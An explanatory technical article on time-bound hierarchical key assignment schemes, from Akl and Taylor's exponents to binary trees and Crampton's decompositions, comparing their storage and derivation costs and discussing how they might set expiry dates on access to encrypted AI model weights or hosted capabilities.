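# Time-bound hierarchical key assignment and expiring access to AI model weights and capabilities

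## Keys, access tiers and time periods

Time-bound hierarchical key assignment is a family of cryptographic methods for controlling access by tier and by date. A central party, the issuer, gives each customer a short secret. The customer combines the secret with public data to compute the encryption keys for their own tier and every tier below it, for the dates they have paid for. They cannot compute keys for other dates or for higher tiers. Tzeng published the first scheme of this kind in 2002, in *A time-bound cryptographic key assignment scheme for access control in a hierarchy*, and proposed it for broadcasting data to users at different security levels and for backing up keys. Later schemes are often intended for subscription services.

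AI developers can face a similar problem when they want a customer's right to run a model to end on a certain day, or want to give a customer access to a restricted ability of a model for only a few months. How well a subscription method works here depends on what the keys lock and who controls the machine where the customer unlocks it.

### Locking a large file with a small key

The valuable part of a model that a developer gives to a customer is a file of weights, the numbers that a neural network learns in training and that determine how it turns an input into an output. These files are big; Qwen3-32B, an openly available language model with 32 billion weights, takes up more than 60 gigabytes of memory. Anyone with the file and ordinary software can run the model, copy it or pass it on.

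Encryption is the obvious way to restrict access to a file. In symmetric encryption, the same key scrambles and unscrambles the file, and the scrambled file is useless without it. A 256-bit key is only 32 bytes, whatever the size of the file.

Encrypting a separate 60-gigabyte copy for every customer would be wasteful, so the usual solution is key wrapping. The developer encrypts the file once with a random data key, then encrypts that data key separately for each customer, using a key the customer holds. A thousand customers then need one large encrypted file and a thousand wrapped keys of a few dozen bytes each. To add a customer later, the developer wraps the data key again and leaves the large file unchanged.

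Zhu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *CryptoTensors*, built a file format for language models on this principle. Their software encrypts each matrix of weights under its own random data key and wraps all the data keys under one master key, which goes only to authorised users. The encrypted file can be posted on a public website. For Qwen3-32B, which has 707 such matrices, the wrapped keys and accompanying information added about 178 kilobytes. Loading the model with a popular software library took 108 seconds instead of 21, but most of the extra time was spent copying data in memory. Decryption took about 14 percent of the loading time for one large matrix the team profiled. Once in memory, the model produced text about as fast as it did without encryption.

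The schemes' other tool is the pseudorandom function. It takes a secret key and a label, which can be any text, and returns a string that looks random to anyone without the key. The same key and label always give the same string, so nobody has to store the results. Someone who has seen the outputs for a hundred labels still cannot predict the output for a new one or work out the key. Atallah, Blanton and Frikken (2007), in *Incorporating Temporal Capabilities in Existing Key Management Schemes*, base a whole time-bound scheme on such functions and note that HMAC, a standard construction, computes them very efficiently.

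In *A Model Obfuscation and Controllable Authorization Scheme for Deep Learning* (Song, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the owner of a neural network keeps a single master key and derives each user's key by applying HMAC to the user's identifier under the master key. Each user gets a different key and cannot compute anyone else's, while the owner can recompute any of them.

### Tiers first, then dates

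Cryptographers worked on access tiers well before they worked on time periods. Akl and Taylor (1983), in *Cryptographic Solution to a Multilevel Security Problem*, considered a hierarchy in which people may read whatever those below them may read. Each access tier, or class, has its own key. If people were given every key they are entitled to, those near the top would have to store a great many. In Akl and Taylor's scheme, a member of a high class stores only one key and computes the lower ones from it when needed.

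*An Optimal Algorithm for Assigning Cryptographic Keys to Control Access* (MacKinnon, Taylor and colleagues, 1985), which Akl co-wrote, restates the method. The issuer picks a secret number K₀ and two large secret primes, and publishes the product of the primes, M. Each class gets a public exponent, and its key is K₀ raised to that exponent, modulo M. The issuer chooses the exponents so that a higher class's exponent divides the exponent of every class below it. A member of the higher class can then obtain a lower key by raising their own key to the quotient of the two exponents, modulo M. Deriving a higher key from a lower one would require extracting a root modulo M without knowing the primes, and the security of RSA rests on the assumption that this is infeasible.

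Divisibility alone does not prevent collusion, in which several holders pool their secrets to compute a key that none of them is allowed to have. Suppose a newspaper sells a news package, a sport package, and a full package that contains both and adds the archive. Exponents of 1 for the full package, 2 for news and 3 for sport obey the divisibility rule, but a news subscriber and a sport subscriber can together divide K₀³ by K₀² to get K₀, the key to the full package. Exponents of 1, 10 and 6 prevent this, because multiplying any powers of K₀¹⁰ and K₀⁶ together always gives an even power of K₀. Akl and Taylor's own rule for choosing exponents gives these numbers if the full, news and sport packages are assigned the primes 2, 3 and 5 respectively. However, MacKinnon and colleagues estimate that with 100 classes the exponents can run to about 212 digits.

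Keys in a scheme like this never expire. *Provably-Secure Time-Bound Hierarchical Key Assignment Schemes* (Ateniese, De Santis and colleagues, 2012) also uses a newspaper to explain why that is a problem. Its online newspaper sells packages that cover different topics and form a hierarchy, with single topics at the bottom. A reader subscribes to one package for a week, a month or a year. The newspaper has a new key for every topic in each period, and a subscriber should be able to compute only the keys for the topics in their package on the dates of their subscription.

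The newspaper could send each subscriber all of those keys. But with a new key every day, a system running for a few years has thousands of periods, as Atallah and colleagues note, and a long subscription to a large package would mean storing thousands of keys for each topic. The newspaper could instead set up a new scheme for every period, using one that doesn't handle time, such as Akl and Taylor's. Ateniese and colleagues reject this as impractical because a subscriber may still have to store one secret per period, the public data grows with the number of periods, and deriving a key takes a lot of computation. Time-bound schemes are designed to reduce secret storage, public data and computation, but no single scheme in their paper is best on all three.

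### The definition

A period is the shortest unit of time that has its own key, such as a day or a month. A holder is a customer or device with a secret from the issuer. An interval is an unbroken run of periods for which a holder is authorised. A year of 365 daily periods contains 66,795 possible intervals, since a subscription can start on any day and end on that day or any later one.

In the definition of Ateniese and colleagues, a time-bound hierarchical key assignment scheme is a pair of algorithms.

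- **Gen** is the issuer's algorithm, and it uses randomness. Its inputs are a security parameter, which sets how hard the keys should be to break, the hierarchy of classes, and the set of all intervals over a sequence of periods. It outputs a secret s(u, λ) for every class u and interval λ, a period key k(u, t) for every class u and period t, and a public table, pub.
- **Der** is the holder's algorithm, and it involves no randomness. A holder in class u with interval λ puts in their secret s(u, λ), the public table, the class v whose key they want and the period t. The output is the period key k(v, t).

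The two must fit together. Leaving out the inputs that are the same for everyone, the requirement is that

Der(u, v, λ, s(u, λ), t, pub) = k(v, t)

whenever v is u itself or a class below u, and t is one of the periods in λ. With monthly periods, a reader who holds the full package from March to May can compute the sport key for April. A reader with only the sport package for the same three months can compute that key too, but not the news key for April, and neither reader can compute any key for June. The equation covers only what holders can compute. What they must not be able to compute, even when they pool their secrets, is the subject of separate security definitions.

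Atallah and colleagues split the issuer's work into two algorithms. Gen sets up the system, and Assign computes a customer's secret when that customer arrives, so the issuer does not have to prepare tens of thousands of secrets that customers may never request.

The holder receives the content separately. In the system that Atallah and colleagues describe, the provider encrypts each period's material under that period's key and posts it publicly or broadcasts it. The definition would also allow a period key to encrypt something much smaller, such as the data key of a wrapped model. That use is an inference, because the papers on these schemes do not discuss models.

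The t in the definition is only a label, and Der's output does not depend on the current time. Atallah and colleagues use this to allow periods in the past, so a customer might buy access to historical records for the year 1920. They also consider limiting both the period the data covers and the period in which it can be read, so that a customer who buys the 1920 data may read it for two weeks from today.

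After setting up the system, the issuer has little to do. Ateniese and colleagues describe it as active only when it distributes secrets. Atallah and colleagues assume no private channel between provider and customer after that point, and they allow the customer to stay offline. They contrast this with broadcast encryption, used for services such as pay television, where most schemes require each receiver to get a key update in every period. An offline customer still needs a copy of the public table, or at least the entries that lead to their keys.

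The arrangement depends entirely on trusting the issuer, because it generates every key. In *Supporting dynamic updates in storage clouds with the Akl–Taylor scheme*, Castiglione, De Santis and colleagues assume that nobody can compromise the issuer, but concede that it is a single point of failure.

### Weights on a customer's machine and capabilities on a server

In one form of access to AI, the customer runs the weights on their own machines. Song and colleagues describe how developers have moved models out of the cloud and into phone apps, connected devices and other companies' software, where attackers can extract them at fairly low cost. The customer has the encrypted file, the secret and the processor that decrypts the file. At some point that processor must hold plaintext weights, the decrypted numbers that anyone can run or copy. Some systems try to confine these weights to a trusted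 execution environment, a hardware-isolated part of the machine whose memory the operator is not supposed to be able to read.

In the other case, the weights never leave the developer, and the customer sends requests to a hosted service. The developer wants to put a time limit on access to a capability, such as detailed help with finding software vulnerabilities that is reserved for vetted security teams. The server handles every request, so it can check the customer's account each time. This suggests that the main advantage of time-bound schemes, that holders can work out their keys without contacting anyone, is very useful in the first case but much less so in the second.

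The two cases also differ in how access can end. Expiry ends access on a date the issuer fixed when it handed out the secret. Time-bound schemes provide this by construction, in the sense that the secret can't be used to derive any period key after that date, though it can still be used to derive the earlier ones. Revocation ends access before that date, perhaps because a customer has stopped paying or has leaked their secret, and it requires changing something after the secret has been handed out. Castiglione and colleagues observe that in schemes without time periods, removing a single user from a class takes a sequence of key replacements.

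Revocation usually requires state, which is information that someone must store, keep current and protect from being reset. Examples include a list of cut-off customers, a count of the requests a customer has used, and a record of the latest date a machine has recorded. If the customer can restore last month's copy of the list, the revocation is undone. Der needs no such state. The holder's secret and the public table stay the same from one period to the next unless the issuer makes changes.

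### AI systems that come close

As of December 2026, no published system appears to use time-bound hierarchical key assignment for model weights. The closest scheme is probably that of Song and colleagues, in which every customer receives the same protected model and a personal key that the owner derives from a master key. The scheme has no tiers or time periods, and Song and colleagues leave revocation and time-based authorisation to future work. The file format of Zhu and colleagues includes access policies, which a key server can check before it releases the master key. A policy could presumably include an end date, but the server would enforce it without any key derivation.

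*Trustworthy and Controllable Professional Knowledge Utilization in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a system in which owners lease adapters (small sets of extra weights that specialise a model) to clients, and hardware enclaves enforce the lease terms. *SpanKey* (2026) describes a network that gives useful predictions only to users with a valid key. SpanKey leaves the weights unencrypted and offers no cryptographic guarantee of confidentiality.

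It is harder to tell whether commercial products use these schemes. A security vendor lists time-based licensing among the features of Irdeto's *AI model protection*, and a company could use one of the schemes internally without publishing the fact. Outside AI, at least one published design builds on them. *Arcula* (2019), a cryptocurrency wallet, has a time-bound version in which users can derive their keys only for a given period, such as a month.

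## Deriving period keys from a binary tree

A binary tree is the simplest efficient way to let a holder compute consecutive period keys. The issuer generates every key from one secret using only a hash function, and publishes no table. However, most holders get several secrets instead of one, and a tree covers only one class.

### Growing the tree

The issuer starts with a random secret, the root, and computes two child secrets from it with a one-way function, which is easy to calculate but infeasible to reverse. Each child yields two more secrets in the same way. In *TimeCrypt* (Burkhalter, Hithnawi and colleagues, 2018), a node with secret x has the left child H(0‖x) and the right child H(1‖x), where H is a hash function and 0‖x means x with a 0 in front of it. After d rounds the bottom row has 2ᵈ secrets, the leaves, and each leaf is the key for one period. Nine rounds give 512 daily keys,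 enough for almost 17 months.

The issuer has to store only the root secret, and can compute any one key from it without computing the whole tree. Periods are numbered from zero, and the binary digits of a period's number give the path from the root to its key, with 0 for left and 1 for right. In a 16-leaf tree, the sixth period is number 5, or 0101 in binary, so the issuer reaches its key by going left, right, left, then right.

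Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali invented this tree in *How to Construct Random Functions* (1983) to build a pseudorandom function, one that maps k-bit strings to k-bit strings and that no efficient test can distinguish from a random function. The root is the function's key, and the leaves are its outputs. A truly random function of this kind would need a table with 2ᵏ entries. The tree has 2ᵏ leaves, but they don't all have to be written out, because any one of them can be computed from the root in k steps.

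Briscoe's *MARKS* laid the leaves of such a tree along a timeline in 1999, three years before Tzeng's scheme. Briscoe worked at BT on multicast, in which a sender transmits one stream to many receivers. In most multicast systems of the time, the sender had to change the key and inform all the other receivers whenever someone joined or left. In *MARKS*, the key changes on a fixed schedule instead, and each customer buys a stretch of the key sequence. One of Briscoe's examples is an online game that charges by the minute of play. If players pay in advance, the servers that hand out the secrets don't need to keep records about them, so the operator can run as many of these servers as it likes.

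### Covering an interval

A holder receives the few nodes that together cover all of their periods and no others. *Practical and Efficient Cryptographic Enforcement of Interval-Based Access Control Policies* (Crampton, 2018) gives the example of a holder with access to periods 2 to 15 in a tree of 16 periods, who receives six secrets, for period 2, periods 3–4, 5–8, 9–12, 13–14 and period 15. The root's secret alone would cover all of these periods, but it would also give access to periods 1 and 16.

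Briscoe's procedure for choosing the nodes works upwards from the first and last leaves of the interval. If the first leaf is a right child, its parent also covers the leaf before it, which the holder has not paid for, so the issuer hands over the first leaf itself and moves the start of the interval one place to the right. Likewise, if the last leaf is a left child, its parent would cover one period too many, so the issuer hands over that leaf and moves the end one place to the left. The issuer then repeats the test on the parents of the remaining leaves, and continues up the tree until the two ends meet or cross. If they meet at a node, the issuer hands over that node too.

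Suppose a developer sells a 90-day licence for days 91 to 180 and uses a 512-leaf tree with one leaf per day. The issuer hands over no nodes from the bottom row, because day 91 is a left child and day 180 a right child. One row up, the node for days 91–92 is a right child, so the issuer hands it over. The full procedure produces six nodes.

| Days under the node | Number of days | Steps from the node to a day key |
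|---|---|---|
| 91–92 | 2 | 1 |
| 93–96 | 4 | 2 |
| 97–128 | 32 | 5 |
| 129–160 | 32 | 5 |
| 161–176 | 16 | 4 |
| 177–180 | 4 | 2 |

One node for days 129–192 could replace the last three, but it would extend the licence by 12 days. With 32-byte secrets, the customer stores 192 bytes, compared with 2,880 bytes for all 90 day keys. To compute the key for day 100, they start from the node for days 97–128 and go left three times, then right twice.

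For a tree with n periods, Crampton gives a maximum of 2(log₂ n − 1) keys per holder and log₂ n derivation steps. For 512 periods, that is 16 keys and nine steps. No holder reaches both maxima. A customer licensed for days 2 to 511 needs all 16 keys, but each of those days is at most seven steps below one of them. Only a holder of the root key, which gives access to all 512 days, needs nine steps.

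Briscoe's version of the bound depends on the length of the interval instead of the size of the tree. For N periods it is 2(log(N + 2) − 1), so a 90-day licence never needs more than 11 secrets, whenever it starts. How well an interval lines up with the tree can matter more than its length. The 64 days from 129 to 192 need only one secret, while a licence for days 256 and 257 needs two, because those two days are in different halves of the tree.

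### Why a node opens only what lies below it

Anyone with a node can compute everything under it, because the function and the labels are public. To reach a key outside their interval, they would have to go up the tree first. The customer in the example has the node for days 177–180 but not the one for days 181–184. The issuer computed both from the node for days 177–184. To get the key for day 181, the customer would have to recover that parent node by reversing the one-way function.

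Even if the function is hard to reverse, the two children of a node might be related in a way that lets someone holding one work out the other. Briscoe assumed that knowing both children gives no useful shortcut to the parent, and said he had no proof. Goldreich and colleagues had already dealt with the problem by starting from a stronger tool, a pseudorandom generator, which stretches a short random string into a longer one that no efficient test can tell from random. They use the first half of the output as the left child and the second half as the right, so the two together look like independent random strings.

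The proof goes through the tree row by row. It uses a series of trees in which the secrets in row i are truly random and everything below them is computed as usual. With i = 0 this is the real tree, and with i = k the leaves themselves are random. If some efficient test could distinguish the first tree from the last, it would also distinguish two neighbouring trees in the series. Neighbouring trees differ only in whether certain pairs of siblings came from the generator or were chosen at random, so the test would break the generator. Breaking the tree is therefore at least roughly as hard as breaking the generator.

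Goldreich and colleagues proved this for an attacker who sees leaves. A holder in a time-bound scheme also gets nodes from the middle of the tree, a case that cryptographers studied formally much later. In *Delegatable Pseudorandom Functions and Applications*, Kiayias, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2013) define a function whose owner can let someone else evaluate it only on a chosen subset of inputs. Many proofs for such trees assume that the attacker picks a target before seeing any secrets. In *Adaptive Security for Constrained PRFs*, Cheng and Jaeger (2025) drop this assumption and prove security for practical constructions that generalise the 1983 tree.

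Customers who pool their secrets can compute only the keys for the periods they have already bought between them. If one has January and another has March, they still can't compute the key for February. Briscoe was more worried about customers sharing what they have bought. A group of players could each buy a different hour of the game and swap secrets, or one customer could buy the whole sequence and resell parts below the official price. The tree can't prevent either, because a node works for anyone who has it. Briscoe suggested watermarking the decrypted stream, but this only helps trace leaks that reach complete outsiders. For sharing among paying customers, he had no solution that didn't require special hardware.

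He also accepted that the issuer must fix the end of each interval in advance. Other schemes put group members in the tree instead of periods, so that the sender can remove a member early.

### Speed

Briscoe shows that a holder who uses the keys in order and keeps intermediate results needs fewer than two hash operations per key on average. Computing the keys for all 90 days in the example takes 168 operations. Briscoe estimated under 10 microseconds per key on 1999 computers.

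He also compared the scheme with a multicast system that can remove customers at any moment. For a pay-television channel with ten million viewers, a tenth of whom tune in or out within fifteen minutes, he estimated that the other system might send every viewer tens of kilobytes of key updates each second. His would send each viewer a few hundred bytes once, at the start of perhaps four hours of viewing. He conceded that the comparison isn't quite fair, since his scheme can't remove customers at any moment.

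Burkhalter and colleagues made more recent measurements on TimeCrypt, a database that stores encrypted streams of readings from devices such as health trackers. Each short stretch of a stream has its own key, and the owner can share any range of dates by handing over tree nodes. With a tree of about a billion keys, encrypting or decrypting one value took 5.1 microseconds on a laptop, mostly to derive the keys, and about a millisecond on a small 32-megahertz device. A recipient could derive 400,000 keys per second. Sharing a year of data from 1,000 streams took 1.28 megabytes of key material, compared with 50 gigabytes for a list of all the keys. The owner could prepare the 1.28 megabytes in 145 milliseconds.

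At that rate, deriving the 90 keys in the example licence would take well under a millisecond, which is negligible compared with the time it takes to load a large encrypted model.

TimeCrypt also shows that a system can leak information even when the tree keeps the keys secret. The database has to add up encrypted readings without decrypting them, so it hides each reading by adding the difference between two neighbouring keys. When consecutive readings are summed, all but the first and last keys cancel out. A recipient who has two separate date ranges can therefore compute the total of the readings in the gap between them without having any of the gap's keys. Burkhalter and colleagues offer a mode that limits this leak but makes decryption slower. The standard encryption that a developer would use for a file of weights does not have this problem, which comes from the special encryption used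 for sums.

### Safecloud

*Safecloud* (Magarshak, June 2026) describes a storage network that uses similar keys to grant access to ranges of a stream. Safecloud cuts a file into chunks, encrypts each one on the owner's device, and stores the results in strangers' browser tabs. The owner can give a viewer access to part of a film, such as a preview or a single chapter, or to the captions without the video. A range in Safecloud covers positions in a file rather than dates, but the problem of deriving keys is the same.

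Every key comes from one 32-byte root through HKDF, a standard key derivation function. For a range that starts at chunk S and ends just before chunk E, the owner derives a subtree key using a label that contains S and E. The key for chunk i comes from the subtree key and the chunk's position within the range, i − S. Magarshak proves that the owner and a viewer with the subtree key derive the same chunk keys. He also proves that, if HKDF behaves like a pseudorandom function, the viewer learns nothing useful about the root or the keys for other ranges and tracks. Each chunk key takes one derivation from the subtree key, so a viewer can jump to any point in the range without computing the keys before it.

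Magarshak presents this as an improvement on storing one key for every chunk, because a viewer needs only one key for a range of any length. However, the formulas suggest that the owner would have to choose the ranges before encrypting, or encrypt the chunks again. If the owner encrypts a film as one range, chunks 0 to 99, the key for chunk 7 depends on the labels 0 and 100. If the owner later derives a subtree key for chunks 5 to 14, the viewer will compute a different key for chunk 7, and it won't open the stored chunk. A binary tree doesn't have this limitation, because its leaves stay the same whichever interval a customer buys, but it usually takes several secrets to cover the interval.

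The paper reports no measurements, but Magarshak lists the tests he plans, including how long a viewer waits after jumping to a new point. Key derivation, encryption and range grants already run. Each grant also comes with a signed permission that has an expiry date. The network's servers are meant to check this permission before they deliver a chunk, but at the time of the paper they accepted it without verifying it. Even with this check, a viewer keeps any subtree key they have already received, so the owner has to replace the keys for that range to shut them out.

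### One secret and several classes

The definition of a time-bound scheme allows a holder's secret to be any string, including a bundle of tree nodes. But most work on key assignment assumes that each holder has a single key, and Crampton argues that single-key schemes are more practical. The difference in storage is small for a system of modest size, since a holder in a 512-day system needs at most 16 secrets, which take up 512 bytes. Atallah and colleagues say that the tree's simplicity makes it the better choice when there are few periods, though they prefer other schemes for the thousands of periods they have in mind.

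The lack of classes is more serious. Briscoe's tree controls access to one stream and provides no way to derive a lower class's keys from a higher class's. The newspaper with a full package, a news package and a sport package could use three separate trees and give full subscribers nodes from each. A full subscription for the 90 days in the example would then require 18 secrets instead of six, and the number would grow with each additional class below the subscriber's own.

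Alternatively, the issuer can give each holder nodes from only one tree and link the trees. For every period, the issuer publishes the news key and the sport key, each encrypted under that period's key for the full package. A full subscriber derives the day's key from their own tree and uses it to decrypt the other two. This requires a public table again, whose size Atallah and colleagues give as the number of links in the hierarchy times the number of periods. With two links and 512 days, the newspaper has to publish 1,024 entries. Since the issuer already has to maintain a table, it can add entries that let each holder start from a single secret.

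## Deriving keys from one secret and a public table

In a binary tree each node has only one parent, so the issuer can define the child's secret as a function of the parent's. This stops working when every holder starts from a single secret. A customer with access from March to May and one with access from April to June must both be able to compute the April key. In a year of monthly periods, 36 different intervals contain April. If each interval has its own random secret, a function that everyone can compute will not turn all 36 secrets into the same key. The issuer therefore publishes a table with a correction for each case.

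### Edges as table entries

Atallah and colleagues describe such a system as a directed graph, a set of nodes joined by one-way connections called edges. Each node v has a random secret key k(v) and a public label ℓ(v). An edge from v to w means that anyone with k(v) can compute k(w). For every edge, the issuer publishes the value

y(v, w) = k(w) ⊕ F(k(v), ℓ(w))

F is a pseudorandom function, such as HMAC, and ⊕ is XOR, which combines two strings bit by bit. XORing with the same string twice restores the original. The issuer masks the child's key with a random-looking string computed from the parent's key and the child's label, so each edge leaving v has a different mask. A holder of k(v) computes the same string, XORs it with the table entry and gets k(w). Someone who has only the child's key can work out the mask but not the parent's key, so keys can be derived only from parent to child.

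Each edge adds one entry to the table, which is 32 bytes for 256-bit keys, and following an edge takes one derivation step. Using fewer edges therefore makes the table smaller, while shortening the paths makes derivation faster. For the graph to enforce the subscriptions, Crampton also requires that a path exist from an interval to a period if and only if the period lies in the interval.

The simplest graph that Atallah and colleagues consider has one node per interval. Every interval longer than one period has two edges, one to the same interval without its first period and one to the same interval without its last. A year of 12 months has 78 intervals, 66 of them longer than a month, so the table has 132 entries. But a subscriber with the key for the full year can remove only one month at a time, so reaching any monthly key takes 11 steps. With 365 daily periods, it would take 364.

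The usual remedy is a shortcut edge, which directly connects two nodes that already have a path between them. The shortcut makes the table longer but gives nobody new access, because the holder at the start of the path could already reach its end.

### One step and a very large table

In their two-level encryption-based construction, Ateniese and colleagues connect every interval directly to every period in it. They use an ordinary symmetric encryption scheme instead of the XOR mask, so each table entry is a period key encrypted under the secret of one interval. The holder looks up the entry for their interval and the period they want, and recovers the key with one decryption, however long the interval is.

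To count the entries for one class, note that m periods contain m − i + 1 intervals of length i, and that each of these needs i entries. For 12 months, the twelve one-month intervals need 12 entries, the eleven two-month intervals need 22, and so on up to the full year, which needs 12. The total for m periods is

1·m + 2·(m − 1) + … + m·1 = m(m + 1)(m + 2)/6

which is 364 for 12 months. Because the total grows with the cube of the number of periods, a year of daily keys needs 8,171,255 entries. At 32 bytes each, the monthly table takes up about 12 kilobytes and the daily one about 261 megabytes.

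Access tiers make the table larger still, because an interval in a higher class also needs entries for the keys of every class below. If a service has three nested tiers, the top tier's holders need keys for three classes, the middle tier's for two and the bottom tier's for one, so the table is six times as large as for a single class. It has 2,184 entries for 12 months and 49,027,530 for 365 days, and the 365-day table takes up about 1.6 gigabytes.

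Ateniese and colleagues point out that the issuer can organise the table so that a holder reads only the relevant parts. A customer with a 90-day licence for one class needs 90 entries, or 2,880 bytes, the same size as a plain list of the 90 daily keys. In effect, the issuer publishes an encrypted copy of every list it might otherwise have had to send. The customer benefits because only 32 bytes have to stay secret. The entries are useless to anyone else, so the customer can keep them on an ordinary disk or fetch them one at a time.

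The same paper contains a scheme that makes the opposite trade-off. It uses a pairing, a function e on certain mathematical groups for which e(gᵃ, gᵇ) = e(g, g)ᵃᵇ. Each class u has a secret number π(u), and each period t has one, δ(t). A holder in class u gets g raised to π(u)·δ(t) for each period they have paid for, and the table contains g raised to π(v)/π(u) for each class v that they may access. When the holder applies the pairing to these two values, π(u) cancels out and the result is the period key, e(g, g) raised to π(v)·δ(t). The table doesn't grow with the number of periods, so three nested tiers need only six entries, and the issuer doesn't need to know in advance how long the service will run. However, a 90-day customer has to store 90 secrets, and Atallah and colleagues expect key derivation to be slower than in any other scheme they compare, because pairings take much more computation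 than encryption or hashing.

### Splitting intervals in half

Crampton's binary decomposition has as many edges as the graph that removes one month at a time, but its edges lead to different intervals. The issuer divides the range of periods in half. Every interval that crosses the dividing line gets two edges, one to its part before the line and one to its part after. The issuer repeats this within each half until only single periods are left.

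Take a subscriber with access from March to November who wants the September key. The year divides between June and July, so the secret for March to November leads to one key for March to June and another for July to November. The rest of the path goes through shorter and shorter intervals:

1. March–November to July–November
2. July–November to July–September
3. July–September to August–September
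4. August–September to September

Each line uses one table entry. The range halves at every step, so m periods need at most log₂ m steps, rounded up, which is four for 12 months and nine for 365 days. The table has two entries for each interval longer than one period, or m(m − 1) in total, which is 132 for 12 months and 132,860 for 365 days. The daily table takes about 4.3 megabytes, compared with 261 megabytes for the two-level scheme.

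Crampton proves that an enforcing graph can't have fewer edges. Every interval longer than one period needs at least two outgoing edges. If it had none, its holder couldn't compute any period keys. If it had only one, everything the holder computes would have to go through the interval at the other end, which must therefore contain all of the holder's periods. Since that interval is a different one, it must also contain at least one more period, and the holder could compute a key they haven't paid for. There are m(m − 1)/2 intervals longer than one period, so the graph needs at least m(m − 1) edges.

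The result holds for schemes in which every interval has its own node and every edge its own table entry, but it doesn't rule out smaller tables in other schemes. In the comparison by Ateniese and colleagues, the time-bound schemes built on Akl and Taylor's exponents also give each holder one secret, and they publish only one value per class and period, or 365 values for each class over a year of daily periods. Deriving a key takes one division and one exponentiation, but the numbers are so large that Ateniese and colleagues consider the method impractical for most hierarchies.

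An offline customer again needs a much smaller table than the full one. Splitting a 90-day interval into single days takes 89 divisions with two edges each, so the customer needs 178 entries, or 5.7 kilobytes. That is twice as much as in the two-level scheme, even though the issuer's complete table is about 60 times smaller.

### Spending table space on fewer steps

Crampton shows how to build several schemes that take more than one step but fewer than nine, by dividing the periods into more than two blocks at once. For a two-step scheme with 12 months, the issuer makes three blocks of four months. The first step leads from the subscriber's interval to the part of it that lies in the block containing the desired month. The interval from March to November, for example, has edges to March–April, May–August and September–November. The second step leads from that part to the month itself.

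Connecting the intervals that cross blocks takes 112 entries, and connecting those within each of the three blocks takes 16, for a total of 160. This is 28 more entries than binary decomposition needs, but it reduces the maximum number of steps from four to two. The trade-off is worse for a year divided into days. If the issuer makes five blocks of 73 days, Crampton's formula gives 497,130 entries, almost four times as many as binary decomposition.

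For longer ranges, it works better to use a different block size at each level. With 256 days, an issuer can make four blocks of 64 days, divide each into four blocks of 16, and connect the intervals within each 16-day block directly to their days. By the same formula, this takes three steps and 94,720 entries, compared with eight steps and 65,280 entries for binary decomposition. In general, this kind of division reduces the number of steps to about log₂ log₂ m, and Crampton notes that the table then stays below 2m² entries for any practical number of periods.

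These tables are small partly because holders can compute period keys but not the secret of every shorter interval within their own. The shortcuts of Atallah and colleagues preserve a path to every shorter interval. The definition of a time-bound scheme doesn't require these paths, so Crampton leaves out edges.

### Two or three secrets per holder

The number of possible intervals grows with the square of the number of periods, so a table with entries for every interval must grow at least as fast. Giving holders a second secret avoids this. Crampton's two-key variant drops the nodes for intervals that cross a dividing line and keeps only those for single periods and for intervals that begin or end at a dividing line. The issuer gives the holder the secrets for the two nodes that together make up their interval. In a 512-day system, a customer licensed for days 91 to 180 gets one secret for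 days 91 to 128 and another for days 129 to 180.

The table for this variant has at most 2m log₂ m entries, with the logarithm rounded up. For 365 days, that is at most 6,570 entries, or 210 kilobytes, and deriving a key takes at most eight steps. A second 32-byte secret therefore reduces the table to about a twentieth of its size under binary decomposition.

Atallah and colleagues use up to three secrets. If a system has 256 days, the issuer first makes 16 blocks of 16 days. The customer with the licence for days 91 to 180 then gets these secrets:

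- one for days 91–96, the end of the first block the licence touches
- one for days 97–176, a run of five whole blocks
- one for days 177–180, the beginning of the last block

For licences that fit inside a single block, the issuer repeats the procedure with smaller blocks. The graph for runs of whole blocks grows with the square of the number of blocks. Since there are only √m blocks, its size grows in proportion to m. Repeating the procedure inside the blocks and adding shortcuts makes the full table somewhat larger.

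The holder first uses their secret to derive what Atallah and colleagues call an enabling key for the day, then uses one more table entry to derive the period key. In the fastest version, the whole derivation takes at most five steps, and the table grows in proportion to m log m log log m. The time the issuer needs to compute a new customer's secrets doesn't depend on the number of periods. Crampton finds the three-key schemes "rather artificial" because they add enabling keys and the information that holders and the issuer need to keep track of those keys.

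Access tiers add less to this table than to the two-level scheme's. In Atallah and colleagues' formula, each class has its own copy of the time graph, and each link between neighbouring classes adds one entry per period. Three nested tiers therefore need three copies of the graph plus two entries per period, while the two-level scheme needs six times the entries. But a top-tier holder may need up to two extra steps down the hierarchy.

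Atallah and colleagues also extend the approach to access that repeats, such as a licence for office hours only. They arrange the periods in a grid of days by times of day, so the licence becomes a rectangle. Crampton's decomposition also works on grids, by cutting each rectangle into up to four parts. For eight days of eight three-hour periods each, his formula gives 3,136 entries and at most three steps. A scheme for plain intervals would need a separate interval for each day's office hours.

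A third group of schemes starts from existing methods for access tiers. De Santis, Ferrara and Masucci (2006), in *New Constructions for Provably-Secure Time-Bound Hierarchical Key Assignment Schemes*, show how to add dates to any provably secure scheme that doesn't handle time. Their constructions use general results about shortening paths in graphs and covering an interval with a few smaller ones, and allow a wide range of trade-offs between the number of secrets, the size of the table and the number of derivation steps. Atallah and colleagues compare two of the three-key versions with their own and find similar performance, except that De Santis and colleagues' tables are larger by a factor of log m.

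### Comparing the schemes for a year

The table below gives the resource requirements for a single class. The binary tree figures are based on 16 leaves for the 12 months and 512 for the 365 days. Where two numbers are separated by a slash, the first is for months and the second for days.

| Scheme | Secrets per holder | Public values, 12 months | Public values, 365 days | Maximum steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
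| Binary tree | up to 6 / 16 | 0 | 0 | 4 / 9 |
| Two-level encryption | 1 | 364 | 8,171,255 | 1 |
| Two-step blocks | 1 | 160 | 497,130 | 2 |
| Binary decomposition | 1 | 132 | 132,860 | 4 / 9 |
| Two-key decomposition | up to 2 | up to 96 | up to 6,570 | 3 / 8 |
| Three-key blocks | up to 3 | no exact count | no exact count | 5 |
| Pairing-based | 1 per period held | 1 | 1 | 1 pairing |
| Akl–Taylor exponents | 1 | 12 | 365 | 1 division and 1 exponentiation, with very large numbers |

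The three-key row has no exact counts because Atallah and colleagues give only an asymptotic bound, which describes how fast the table grows but leaves out constant factors. A table that grows in proportion to m log m log log m could have that many entries or fifty times as many. The growth rate matters more than the constant when m is very large, but a subscription service may have only a few dozen or a few hundred periods. Crampton reports that he couldn't determine the constants for the earlier schemes "despite considerable effort", and argues that this makes it unclear which of them is best for a small system.

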